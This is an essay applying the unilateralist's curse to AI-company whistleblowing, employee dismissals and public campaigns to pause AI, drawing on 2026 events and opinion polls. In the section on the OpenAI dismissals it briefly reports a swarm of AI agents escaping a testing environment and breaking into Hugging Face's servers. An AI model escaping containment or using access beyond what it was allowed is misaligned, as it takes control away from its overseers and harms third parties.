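Appealing to "the wider group" can support restraint or action, depending on whether the phrase means able agents or voters. In the aerosol example, if 500 cities can also afford the project, the number of agents who might make the mistake rises from 20 to 520, and each needs much stronger evidence before acting alone. Giving a vote to people in hot countries who could never afford aerosols doesn't add any able agents. But if most of the world's people live with dangerous heat and want relief, it could turn a vote of nineteen governments to one against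 the project into a popular majority in favour.

An opponent of the project may therefore count all 520 able agents but consult only the governments, while a supporter may count only the governments as able but seek approval from the world's population. The opponent's count is right, since any of the 520 could start the project. But that number doesn't determine whether to consult governments or the whole population.

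If all 520 agree to hold a real vote and abide by it, their number no longer creates a risk, because they make a single decision together. An agent who then demanded the very strong evidence appropriate for acting alone could block a project that the vote had rightly approved. But if each only imagines what the world would choose, there are 520 chances for someone to imagine a majority that doesn't exist, so extra caution is still needed.

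A real majority could still be wrong about whether the project does good overall. Most people might vote for cooler summers even if the aerosols caused droughts that ruined a smaller number of farmers. Their votes would show what most people wanted for themselves, but the able agents would still have to find out what would happen to the farmers.

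## Disclosure by insiders: colleagues or the public as the group

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing that the US military position in Vietnam was hopeless. He would probably have kept them secret if he had imagined a vote among everyone cleared to read them, but he might have gone ahead if he had included the American public in that vote. Employees of AI companies who are thinking of disclosing a danger also have to choose whether to imagine a vote among their colleagues or among the public.

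### Ellsberg's two electorates

In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues discuss the leak alongside the criminal cartel, because the people most likely to welcome it, such as the American public and foreign opponents of the war, had no access to the documents. In the 2016 version, they treat it as part of an objection from history. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed, so a rule against acting alone might have done more harm than good.

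Their reply is similar in both versions: the voters need not be the people able to act, and the principle might have permitted the leak if outsiders had a vote.

This reply is incomplete because Bostrom and colleagues suppose that many outsiders would have voted to leak the Pentagon Papers, but give no evidence that a majority would have. They also don't say when outsiders should have a vote. Without such a rule, people can widen or narrow the group to suit their opinion of a particular leak. The staff of *The Progressive* also appealed to the public's interest when they published how the hydrogen bomb works. Anyone who would give the public a vote on the Pentagon Papers has to either give it a vote on the bomb article too or explain why the cases differ.

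Some reasons for including the public don't depend on how it would have voted on leaking the Pentagon Papers. Americans were paying for the Vietnam War and fighting in it, and some of the officials with access to the papers had their own reputations to protect. These reasons are weaker for publishing how to build a nuclear bomb, because people can debate nuclear policy without knowing that, and the spread of nuclear weapons endangers people in every country. Widening the group therefore answers the objection only if people can give a reason for it before predicting the vote and are willing to apply the same reason to other leaks.

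It is also unclear how Ellsberg's peers would have voted on leaking the papers. Anyone who leaked them risked prison, so some may have kept quiet for that reason alone.

Bostrom and colleagues' other defence is that the curse makes people act alone too often, while pressures such as deference to authority make them do so too rarely. If the two effects roughly cancel out, removing only the curse would make matters worse.

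A simple calculation shows how this could happen with disclosures. Suppose that each of a hundred employees judges correctly nine times in ten whether a disclosure would do good, and that only one in fifty of those who favour it would risk her job to make it. The chance that at least one employee discloses is then 18 per cent if the disclosure would do harm and 84 per cent if it would do good. Without the fear of dismissal, somebody would almost certainly disclose in either case. If only ten employees have the information, the same fear reduces the chance of a harmful disclosure to 2 per cent and that of a good one to 17 per cent. Asking those ten to be more reluctant would mainly suppress good disclosures.

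### What employees' silence shows

At an AI company, a few dozen people may know the result of a dangerous test, while thousands may know how worried their colleagues are. Any of them could tell an outsider. If the dangers are as great as some of them believe, almost everyone in the world is affected. The others' silence means different things depending on whether they were free to speak.

Until 2024, many people who had left OpenAI may not have been free to criticise it. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), news broke that May that the company was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The terms would have indefinitely barred anyone who signed from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts.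 OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign.

Exit terms can make silence almost useless as evidence that disclosure would do harm. Suppose that ten former employees know of a danger, and that each would independently disclose it 40 per cent of the time if disclosure would do good and 5 per cent of the time if it would do harm. If all ten stay silent, the odds that disclosure would do good fall by a factor of about 99. If exit terms silence nineteen out of every twenty who would otherwise have spoken, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.2.

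In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The letter is good evidence that some insiders had kept quiet for reasons other than a belief that disclosure would be harmful. It can't show how many, since thirteen people are a small share of two large organisations.

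### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

This reference analyses two disputes from 2026 in terms of the unilateralist's curse, which the published accounts of them do not mention. The first began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that surpasses humans and can improve itself.

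*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though not fake, and argued that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such systems. That argument treats the electorate as the relevant group, and it would hold even if the companies' staff were the best judges of the risk.

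His posts mainly gave his own assessment, so thousands of current and former employees could have written something similar. Some had already resigned over safety and said so. He therefore had little reason to think that everyone else had considered a public warning and rejected it. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and a response of that size was new.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Evidently, people could share Coxon's fears and stay in their jobs. But the two employees' replies don't show what most staff believed, or whether most staff thought resigning in public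 was wise.

paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They differed over whether to take part in the race. In a question-and-answer session covered by 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese news report, Coxon said that Anthropic's leaders had largely set off the latest race towards self-improving AI because they believed it was inevitable. He also thought they were too quick to dismiss negotiation. Amodei answers that if Anthropic moves too slowly, the wrong people will control the technology, which would also make disaster more likely.

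In Amodei's argument, the relevant group is rival developers, since they decide what happens if Anthropic holds back. Coxon appeals to people outside the industry. A better estimate of the risk would not settle this disagreement, because the two could agree on how large the risk is and still disagree about who should decide whether to take it.

A public warning can also pass a decision to a wider group. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill prompted largely by Coxon's resignation. Coxon did not impose a policy on anyone, and the senators were free to ignore him. But he did impose the effects of his warning, and legislators can't easily reverse them if it drives careful researchers out of the company that worries most about safety.

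### The dismissals at OpenAI

The second dispute concerned a much smaller audience. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called these a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

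Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

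EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. On that reading, whether Korbak acted unilaterally depends mainly on what OpenAI had authorised. If OpenAI had agreed that METR should receive the information he gave it, he was carrying out the company's decision. If he went further, he put his own judgement in place of the company's, although sharing information with one evaluator is far less drastic than publishing it. Neither side has published exactly what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

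Whichever account is right, OpenAI's remaining staff have reason to think they could be fired for a misjudged conversation with an evaluator. The three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, silence from inside OpenAI is now weaker evidence that employees see nothing worth reporting.

### Choosing who hears it

An employee who discloses a danger also chooses who will judge it.

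| Recipient | Who decides what happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The company | It may gain from keeping the matter quiet |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, within the access it has | The company may be able to limit that access |
| Regulator | Public officials | They may lack expertise or the power to act |
| Press | Editors, and then anyone who reads the story | Nobody can take the information back |

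The unilateralist's curse gives little reason to hesitate before telling a manager, because a mistaken report usually wastes only some time. It gives much more reason to hesitate before going to the press. Bostrom and colleagues note that journalists are themselves in a unilateralist situation, since one outlet can release information that all the others have decided to withhold.

A regulator can judge on the public's behalf without publishing what it learns. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that users could get a new model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to evade, and it misrepresents the test results in public. One employee confidentially reports the true results to a government agency.

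The agency's experts could then repeat the tests, ask the company to explain, and consider the people an attack would harm. If the danger is real, they could order the company to fix it, or announce that the model is unsafe without revealing the prompts that defeat its safeguards. Their review resembles the imagined vote of an informed public, except that the officials actually know the facts and are less likely than the employee to assume everyone shares her opinion. They could still be wrong, or too close to the industry.

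Sending every case to the same agency also reduces the curse, as any single shared reviewer does. If the agency wrongly favours publishing a dangerous method 5 per cent of the time, the risk stays at about 5 per cent however many employees leave the decision to it. If employees can instead approach twenty newspapers, each with the same error rate, the risk rises to about 64 per cent.

The agency might also wrongly dismiss a good case. If it does, the employee can usually still go to the press, but she can't withdraw a published story and ask for a private review. That favours starting with a narrow audience, unless the danger is so urgent that waiting would do serious harm.

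Many whistleblowers already follow this order. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has often worked with whistleblowers writes that they usually raise concerns informally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before approaching the media. Some official channels inspire little confidence. Transformer reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's channel ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

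Outside evaluators are a possible middle course. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing them inside the leading AI companies with the same access as employees. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), he immediately committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The evaluators could find a problem without waiting for an employee to risk her career. But each evaluator would be another person who could leak, and a company could end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wanted.

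### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish certain disclosures. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, includes the first US state protections specifically for AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues, who want broader protections, say that the law protects safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than fifty deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A warning about a danger to twenty people could go unprotected. According to Transformer, SB 53 also defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed.

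In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report potential breaches of EU law, and the AI Act specifically protects whistleblowers who work with AI companies. An employee there may have to connect the danger she sees to a legal duty. The directive also protects some people who go public, for instance when earlier reports brought no appropriate action or the danger to the public is imminent.

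The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 1792* still listed it in committee in June 2026. That month Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version had become law by late August.

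The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. An employer that retaliated might have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages. No contract could waive these rights, so exit terms like OpenAI's could not have stopped a former employee from making a protected report. Bullock and Arnold point out that the bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably not reports of highly speculative future harms. It would therefore not have protected Coxon's posts, both because he addressed the public and because much of what he feared concerned systems that don't yet exist.

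Legislators who pass such a law decide in advance whose judgement counts. The employee judges whether she reasonably believes there is a serious danger, and the officials who receive her report decide what to do about it. She doesn't need to count her colleagues or imagine how they would vote. Legislators also choose the recipients before anyone knows which disclosures will follow, so they can't pick the group to get the verdict they want in a particular case, as an admirer of Ellsberg might.

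This is the norm of deferring to institutions, which works only as well as the institution does. If the law lets an employee report to any of several hundred legislators, and each of them can publish the report, the legislator most eager to publish may decide whether it becomes public. A rule that protects only reports to the government is least useful when the government is hiding the problem, as it was in Ellsberg's case. Legal protection also doesn't settle whether a disclosure is wise or justified.

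### What colleagues can see

The case for consulting colleagues is strong when the harm from disclosure depends on facts that outsiders don't know. Suppose an employee wants to publish the prompts that make a model plan cyberattacks, to show people the danger. A colleague on the security team knows that the same prompts work on an older model with millions of users, and that a fix will be ready in two weeks. Most of the public might vote to publish today because they don't know about the older model or the fix.

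Bullock and Arnold raise a related concern that overly broad whistleblower protection could let disgruntled employees hand important technical secrets to competitors. An employee who leaks a training method to show that her company is moving too fast might help a less careful rival catch up. Leaks can also make a company less willing to admit outside evaluators or let its staff write frankly about risks. The person who leaks may never see that harm, because it affects investigations that other people would have carried out later.

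These are good reasons to ask colleagues what they know, but weaker reasons to let them decide. Many hold shares in the company, and Fortune reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone considering disclosure can ask a colleague who objects to name the harm. If the colleague says a fix will be ready in two weeks, the discloser or a regulator can check that, and the objection stops applying once the fix is out. An objection that disclosure would hurt the company doesn't by itself show harm to the public. If the colleague can't explain the harm without revealing another secret, both can take the matter to an official who is allowed to hear it.

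The employee may also be able to split the disclosure. She could tell the public that the model failed a safety test, where the law and her contract allow it, and give the prompts only to the people who can fix the fault. Her colleagues' special knowledge is mostly about the prompts, and the public has much less claim to those than to news of the failure.

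## Public warnings and protest: what each choice of group implies

An employee who posts a dangerous prompt can do the damage alone, because anyone who reads it can use it. But someone who calls for a halt to AI development needs other people to act on the call. It is therefore unclear whether campaigning creates a unilateralist situation, and the answer affects how much a campaigner should care what the majority of any group thinks.

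### Whether one speaker can decide anything

A campaigner, like a lobbyist, can't make law alone. A participant in an online debate about the curse similarly argued that many people have to agree with a text before it has any effect, and that popular texts often express what readers already felt. If that is right, a campaigner's audience works rather like an electorate, and a bad message fails because people ignore it.

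Two early protests are consistent with this, since AI development continued after both. Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. In March 2026 he organised a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office which, according to Transformer, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

But people choose whether to join an audience, so an audience's agreement doesn't show that a majority agrees. A campaign that won over one in a hundred American adults would have more than two million supporters, even though the other 99% had never approved it. Those supporters would be too few to pass a law, but they could still disrupt, offend and frighten people, and a handful of them could do so without asking the rest.

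Before dawn on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested a twenty-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that about two years earlier he had joined a Discord forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt to developing the most advanced AI. He had posted about 34 messages there, and PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence.

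In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and noted that some online commentators had called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". Goldman reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that the attack drew attention to both PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate group with a similar name, although both groups said the suspect had never been a member.

This kind of harm also depends on other people, since commentators have to attach the label and readers have to believe it. But these can be people who disliked the cause from the start, whereas a campaign does good only by persuading people. One extreme act can therefore hurt everyone who shares the cause, even though no single speech can win the policy.

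Prominent safety researchers worried about that. David Krueger warned that terrorism would discredit the movement and justify crackdowns on dissent, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said that when people kill for a cause, leaders who support it feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. The newsletter also reports an objection that such condemnations rest mainly on costs and benefits.

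If people refrain from violence only because they expect it to backfire, the unilateralist's curse applies, because among many frightened people somebody will eventually conclude that it wouldn't. PauseAI's statement avoids this problem by rejecting violence against anyone, whatever it might achieve, which protects the movement better than relying on each person's estimate.

A larger movement is also more likely to include someone who commits a violent act. Suppose each supporter independently had a one-in-100,000 chance of committing one in a given year. The chance of at least one such act would be about 1 per cent with a thousand supporters and 63 per cent with a hundred thousand. The rate is invented, and the calculation exaggerates the danger of recruiting if the recruits would have been just as likely to turn violent without joining.

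A campaign might even lower the rate of violence. Transformer points out that decades of climate activism, including warnings of catastrophe, haven't led to the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. It suggests that organising gives angry people a better alternative to violence, and that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a broad coalition. One attack is too little evidence to tell whether campaigning or the lack of it was more to blame.

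The polls also show no clear damage from the attack. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent in February, before the attack. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) put it at 64 per cent in late September. Jacob Coxon's warning shortly before the second poll may have hidden a fall, and the two pollsters gave respondents different answer options. More importantly, neither poll measured trust in campaigners or safety researchers. An attack is more likely to reduce that trust than to weaken the wish for slower AI.

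Legal but disruptive protest can help or hurt. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab says a movement's radical members can raise the profile of an issue for everyone or tarnish the whole movement, particularly if they turn violent. She cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, as an example of radicals raising an issue's profile. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed to achieve its goals, but more moderate groups working on home insulation gained ground.

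A campaigner can therefore affect the movement's reputation alone, but cannot change AI policy alone. Any harm to that reputation would fall mostly on others who work on AI risk, so they have a claim to be heard about tactics, but no special right to decide whether AI development should halt.

### What the four circles think

A campaigner who wants to follow the imagined-vote norm has to choose what the group votes on as well as who is in it. The vote could be on slowing AI, on halting it, or on her particular campaign. Existing surveys mostly cover slowing AI.

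**AI safety insiders.** There seems to be no representative poll of safety researchers or effective altruists on a halt. One forum participant asked whether anyone had seen one, then guessed that most would oppose a pause for now but also dislike how companies were racing. The guess relied partly on the view of a well-known researcher, who had objected mainly to an early or voluntary pause and was much more open to a binding agreement among the great powers. A useful poll would have to distinguish between these proposals.

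Transformer mentions a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's big mistakes. Their main complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity, and a couple criticised the dismissal of public outreach. This is some evidence that not all insiders distrust campaigning, but a survey of 17 selected experts can't show how the whole community would vote.

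**AI researchers.** Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In that survey, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. A researcher who sees that much danger could still oppose a halt, perhaps because she expects less careful developers to carry on. There appears to be no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks AI researchers directly about a halt.

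Many polls have asked the American public about AI. Pew Research Center's figure comes from a sample of 5,119 people (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). *AI poll results* (2026), from the polling company YouGov, covers regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports majority support for a pause, and its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes how the pollsters found their respondents. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has an interest in the result.

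Two other polls show support for caution but not prohibition. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) finds that most voters prefer measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no restrictions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* finds that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The table shortens the questions but keeps the choices that the pollsters reported.

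| Group | Source | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety insiders | Transformer | 17 prominent experts, about 2024 | What big mistakes is the AI safety community making? | Mainly overly theoretical arguments and insularity |
| AI researchers | Scher and colleagues | Respondents at top AI conferences, 2023 | How likely is an "extremely bad" outcome if AI outperforms humans at all tasks? | 38% said at least 10% |
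| US public | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Should there be an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% in favour |
| US public | Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| US public | *AI poll results* | YouGov poll, April 2026 | Should there be more regulation of AI, less, or no change? | 75% more, 9% no change, 4% less, 11% not sure |
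| US public | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Safe-deployment measures, an outright ban, or no restrictions? | Majority for safe-deployment measures |
| US public | CBS News | Americans, September 2026 | Views on slowing or stopping AI development | Slow it, but don't stop it |
| US public | AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
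| UK public | Transformer, on an Ada Lovelace Institute survey | British public, 2025 | Would laws and regulation make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% yes, up from 62% in 2023 |

None of these polls measures support outside the United States for a halt. A worldwide halt would also bind people in China, India and Nigeria, so an American majority is a poor substitute for a vote of everyone affected.

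**Governments.** Governments' policies give some idea of how they would vote. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC poll finds*, report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. He also rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and Transformer reported that the European Union was set to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. Legislators have shown more interest. Some US senators were working on a safety bill after Coxon resigned, though such a bill can fall far short of a halt.

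Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI and want an international halt, concede that the political will for one doesn't yet exist. A vote of governments would therefore probably fail. Even if it passed with the support of a hundred smaller countries, the United States or China could defeat the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

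### From slower AI to a particular campaign

Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is "broadly popular with the US public". The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent figure supports his claim, but the result depends on the wording. "Until the technology is proven to be safe" is an easy condition to accept, and one respondent might expect the pause to last a year while another might think the proof would never come. When CBS News and the AI Policy Institute separated milder measures from stopping or banning AI, most respondents preferred the milder ones.

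Approving of a pause is also different from approving of a campaign for one. Suppose that 64 per cent of adults want a pause, and that nobody else would approve of a campaign for it. The campaign would then have majority approval only if more than 78 per cent of the pause's supporters approved of it. If three-quarters of them did, 48 per cent of adults would approve.

In a forum debate about why so few safety researchers endorse PauseAI, one critic argued that the idea of pausing AI is bound to be more popular than the organisation, because any group that acts has to choose tactics, priorities and a tone, and each choice puts off some people who like the general idea. The argument implies that a poll about the idea will usually overstate support for the group, but not that PauseAI has chosen badly.

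People may also support a slowdown for reasons the campaigner doesn't share. In a 2025 survey that Transformer cites, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He might sign a petition against driverless trucks but see no reason to halt work on an AI system that designs drugs. A campaigner who warns of extinction can't assume that his answer to a poll about speed means he supports her demand.

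The polls in the table are even less informative about tactics, because none of them measured approval of marches, hunger strikes or blockades. The Insulate Britain case suggests that approval wouldn't settle whether a tactic is worth using, since one that most people disliked may still have helped the cause. A campaigner who strictly follows the imagined vote would give up unpopular tactics even where they work. To judge whether a blockade would do good, she needs evidence about its effects on legislators and the public, and a popularity poll is only a small part of that.

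A protester can truthfully say that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but she would be guessing if she said that most of them support her blockade.

### The dispute over who may speak

In 2023, Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, urged the safety community to try public campaigning. She argued that it had neglected the "outside game" of putting pressure on companies and governments, as distinct from the "inside game" of working within them. ChatGPT had made the public ready to listen, and in one poll that August, 58 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause. She also argued that safety-minded officials and researchers would have to compromise less if voters supported them.

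Elmore had already answered the objection that clumsy campaigners would damage everyone else. She gave an example from animal advocacy, where one organisation runs social media campaigns against the meat producer Tyson Foods while another welcomes Tyson's investment in cultivated meat. In her experience, the radicals made it easier for moderates to be heard. She also expected any one person's behaviour to reflect less on the cause as more people joined the debate.

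Events have only partly supported her second argument. Far more people were discussing AI risk by 2026, yet a single attacker still brought PauseAI under scrutiny. However, there is no sign that legislators have stopped listening to safety researchers because of the attack.

Politicisation was the drawback that worried her most. She imagined Trump calling for a pause and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. Trump instead opposed a slowdown, and by September 2026 AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The gap is wide, but majorities in both parties share the concern. It is unclear from the poll whether campaigners or the president widened the gap.

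Later critics have focused on the harm a campaign might do. Several argue that the safety community has little political capital, and that politicians who hear it demand an unrealistic halt will ignore its more modest proposals. PauseAI's sympathisers think California's vetoed SB 1047, a fairly mild bill that AI companies fought, shows that modest demands don't win the industry's cooperation.

The two sides also disagree about timing. Some opponents of an early pause think society may get only one chance at a pause and should save it until AI systems are more dangerous. Elmore calls this out of touch with how opinion changes, because people grow more willing to consider a pause as they become familiar with the idea, so campaigners have to start years ahead. The dispute is partly empirical. Support for a pause was 58 per cent in the August 2023 poll and 64 per cent in the autumn 2025 one,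 which doesn't support the fear that asking early wears out the public's patience. But the pollsters asked about different pauses, and legislators may lose patience sooner than voters.

Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, objects that a popular movement is likely to end up making misguided proposals, and that a popular strategy exposes reasonable organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". A related argument, made on a forum where PauseAI was seeking support, is that whoever builds a lot of political will may lose control of it to more skilful operators. Railway companies, for example, arguably came to benefit from the commission the US government created to restrain them. AI companies might similarly accept a halt that exempted their own "safety research" and shut out everybody else.

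Under this argument, a campaign's dependence on other people to succeed is a risk, because those who take it up can also redirect it. Somebody writing on PauseAI's behalf replied that a specific demand and organised, well-informed members make capture harder. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch added that concern about AI is growing anyway, and that PauseAI exists to give it a productive direction. The person who passed on the argument still favoured campaigning for a halt.

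A volunteer from the Australian branch met the staff of a member of parliament, who said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Yet surveys suggested that about four in five Australians were concerned about AI's harms. Most of those constituents had probably never thought of writing, so few of them can count as informative abstainers, meaning people who considered a campaign and decided against it.

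These disputes stem from a disagreement about what role the public should play. Leicht sees a large gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and admits he has no solution to it. Rogers thinks many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to grasp complex subjects. Few voters could say how to monitor AI chips, so Leicht's point applies more strongly to designing an international halt than to deciding whether faster progress is worth a chance of catastrophe.

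### Consensus and public buy-in

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The statement, as Scher and colleagues quote it, calls for the ban to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably.

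The statement gives a role to two of the four circles. Scientists would judge whether superintelligence is safe, and the public would decide whether it wants it. Either could keep the ban in place, so requiring both gives strong protection against a mistaken approval. If each wrongly approved an unsafe system 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would do so only 4 per cent of the time. Requiring both also causes more delay. If each rightly approved a safe system 80 per cent of the time, again independently, both would approve it only 64 per cent of the time. This is the spoiler case on a large scale, and the signatories evidently think that wrongly blocking superintelligence is much less harmful than wrongly building it.

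The quoted conditions don't specify which groups must agree. "Scientific consensus" could mean agreement among safety researchers, all AI researchers or scientists in general. The 2023 survey suggests that AI researchers are far from agreeing about the danger. "Public buy-in" could mean a majority in the countries that build the systems or a majority worldwide.

It makes sense to require wider agreement for building superintelligence than for campaigning to ban it. Campaigners can only ask for a ban, and legislators could repeal a mistaken one, while a mistaken superintelligence might be impossible to undo. A critic could also accuse the signatories of a double standard, since they campaign without the consensus they demand from developers, but this would be fair only if they could impose the ban themselves. The statement's conditions are therefore of very little use to the engineer in deciding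 whether she may campaign.

### The engineer's campaign

She wants to start a public campaign to halt AI development, and seventeen of twenty safety researchers are against it.

If the twenty are the electorate, she loses the vote and should stop. That assumes they have a right to decide for everyone, which is hard to defend when a halt would affect billions of people. They may still know something she doesn't, but how much their vote should change her mind depends mostly on how independently they judge. Suppose she starts out 80 per cent confident, and each of the twenty is right 60 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, a vote of seventeen to three against her would reduce her confidence to about 1 per cent. If their judgements have a correlation of 0.3, the twenty count for about as much as three independent people, and by a rough calculation she would still be 63 per cent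 confident.

She can also examine the seventeen's reasons. They expect the campaign to polarise the issue, a realistic worry given the gap between Democrats and Republicans. They also expect it to make AI companies' staff hostile to safety work. The second effect seems less certain now that, according to Ortutay and Sanders, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models are themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

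We don't know whether most AI researchers would support her. On figures from 2023, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. She would lose if all of them supported her and nobody else did, but some of them would oppose a halt, and some researchers who think disaster less likely would still want one.

The American public would probably vote for slower AI. It might vote for a halt described as a pause until AI is proven safe, but would probably reject one it understood as permanent. The campaigner can claim majority support only by assuming that support for a pause carries over to her campaign, and that Americans can decide for everybody else. She would have a much better claim if she changed her campaign to ask for a slowdown and strict safety tests instead.

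Judging by their policies, most governments would probably vote against a halt at present. A campaigner who treated that as a reason to stay silent would be assuming that citizens may campaign only for what their governments already favour, and then no campaign could change a policy. Whether people may campaign for a halt is a separate question, and democratic governments have answered it by allowing campaigns for laws they don't yet support. If she defers to that answer, she may go ahead, and legislators will still decide whether AI development halts.

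The law doesn't protect other people's reputations in the same way, because it lets anyone who is optimistic about a campaign start one. Here she has reason to be more cautious than her own confidence suggests, and it makes sense to consult the twenty researchers, since they would share the damage. She can ask them which tactics they fear most and drop those that add little. She can also ban violence and lawbreaking outright, as PauseAI does, and announce the ban before anything goes wrong.

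She should also choose a name that people won't confuse with an existing group's. PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations with different leaders, but as one forum critic observed, most people will credit or blame both for whatever either does.
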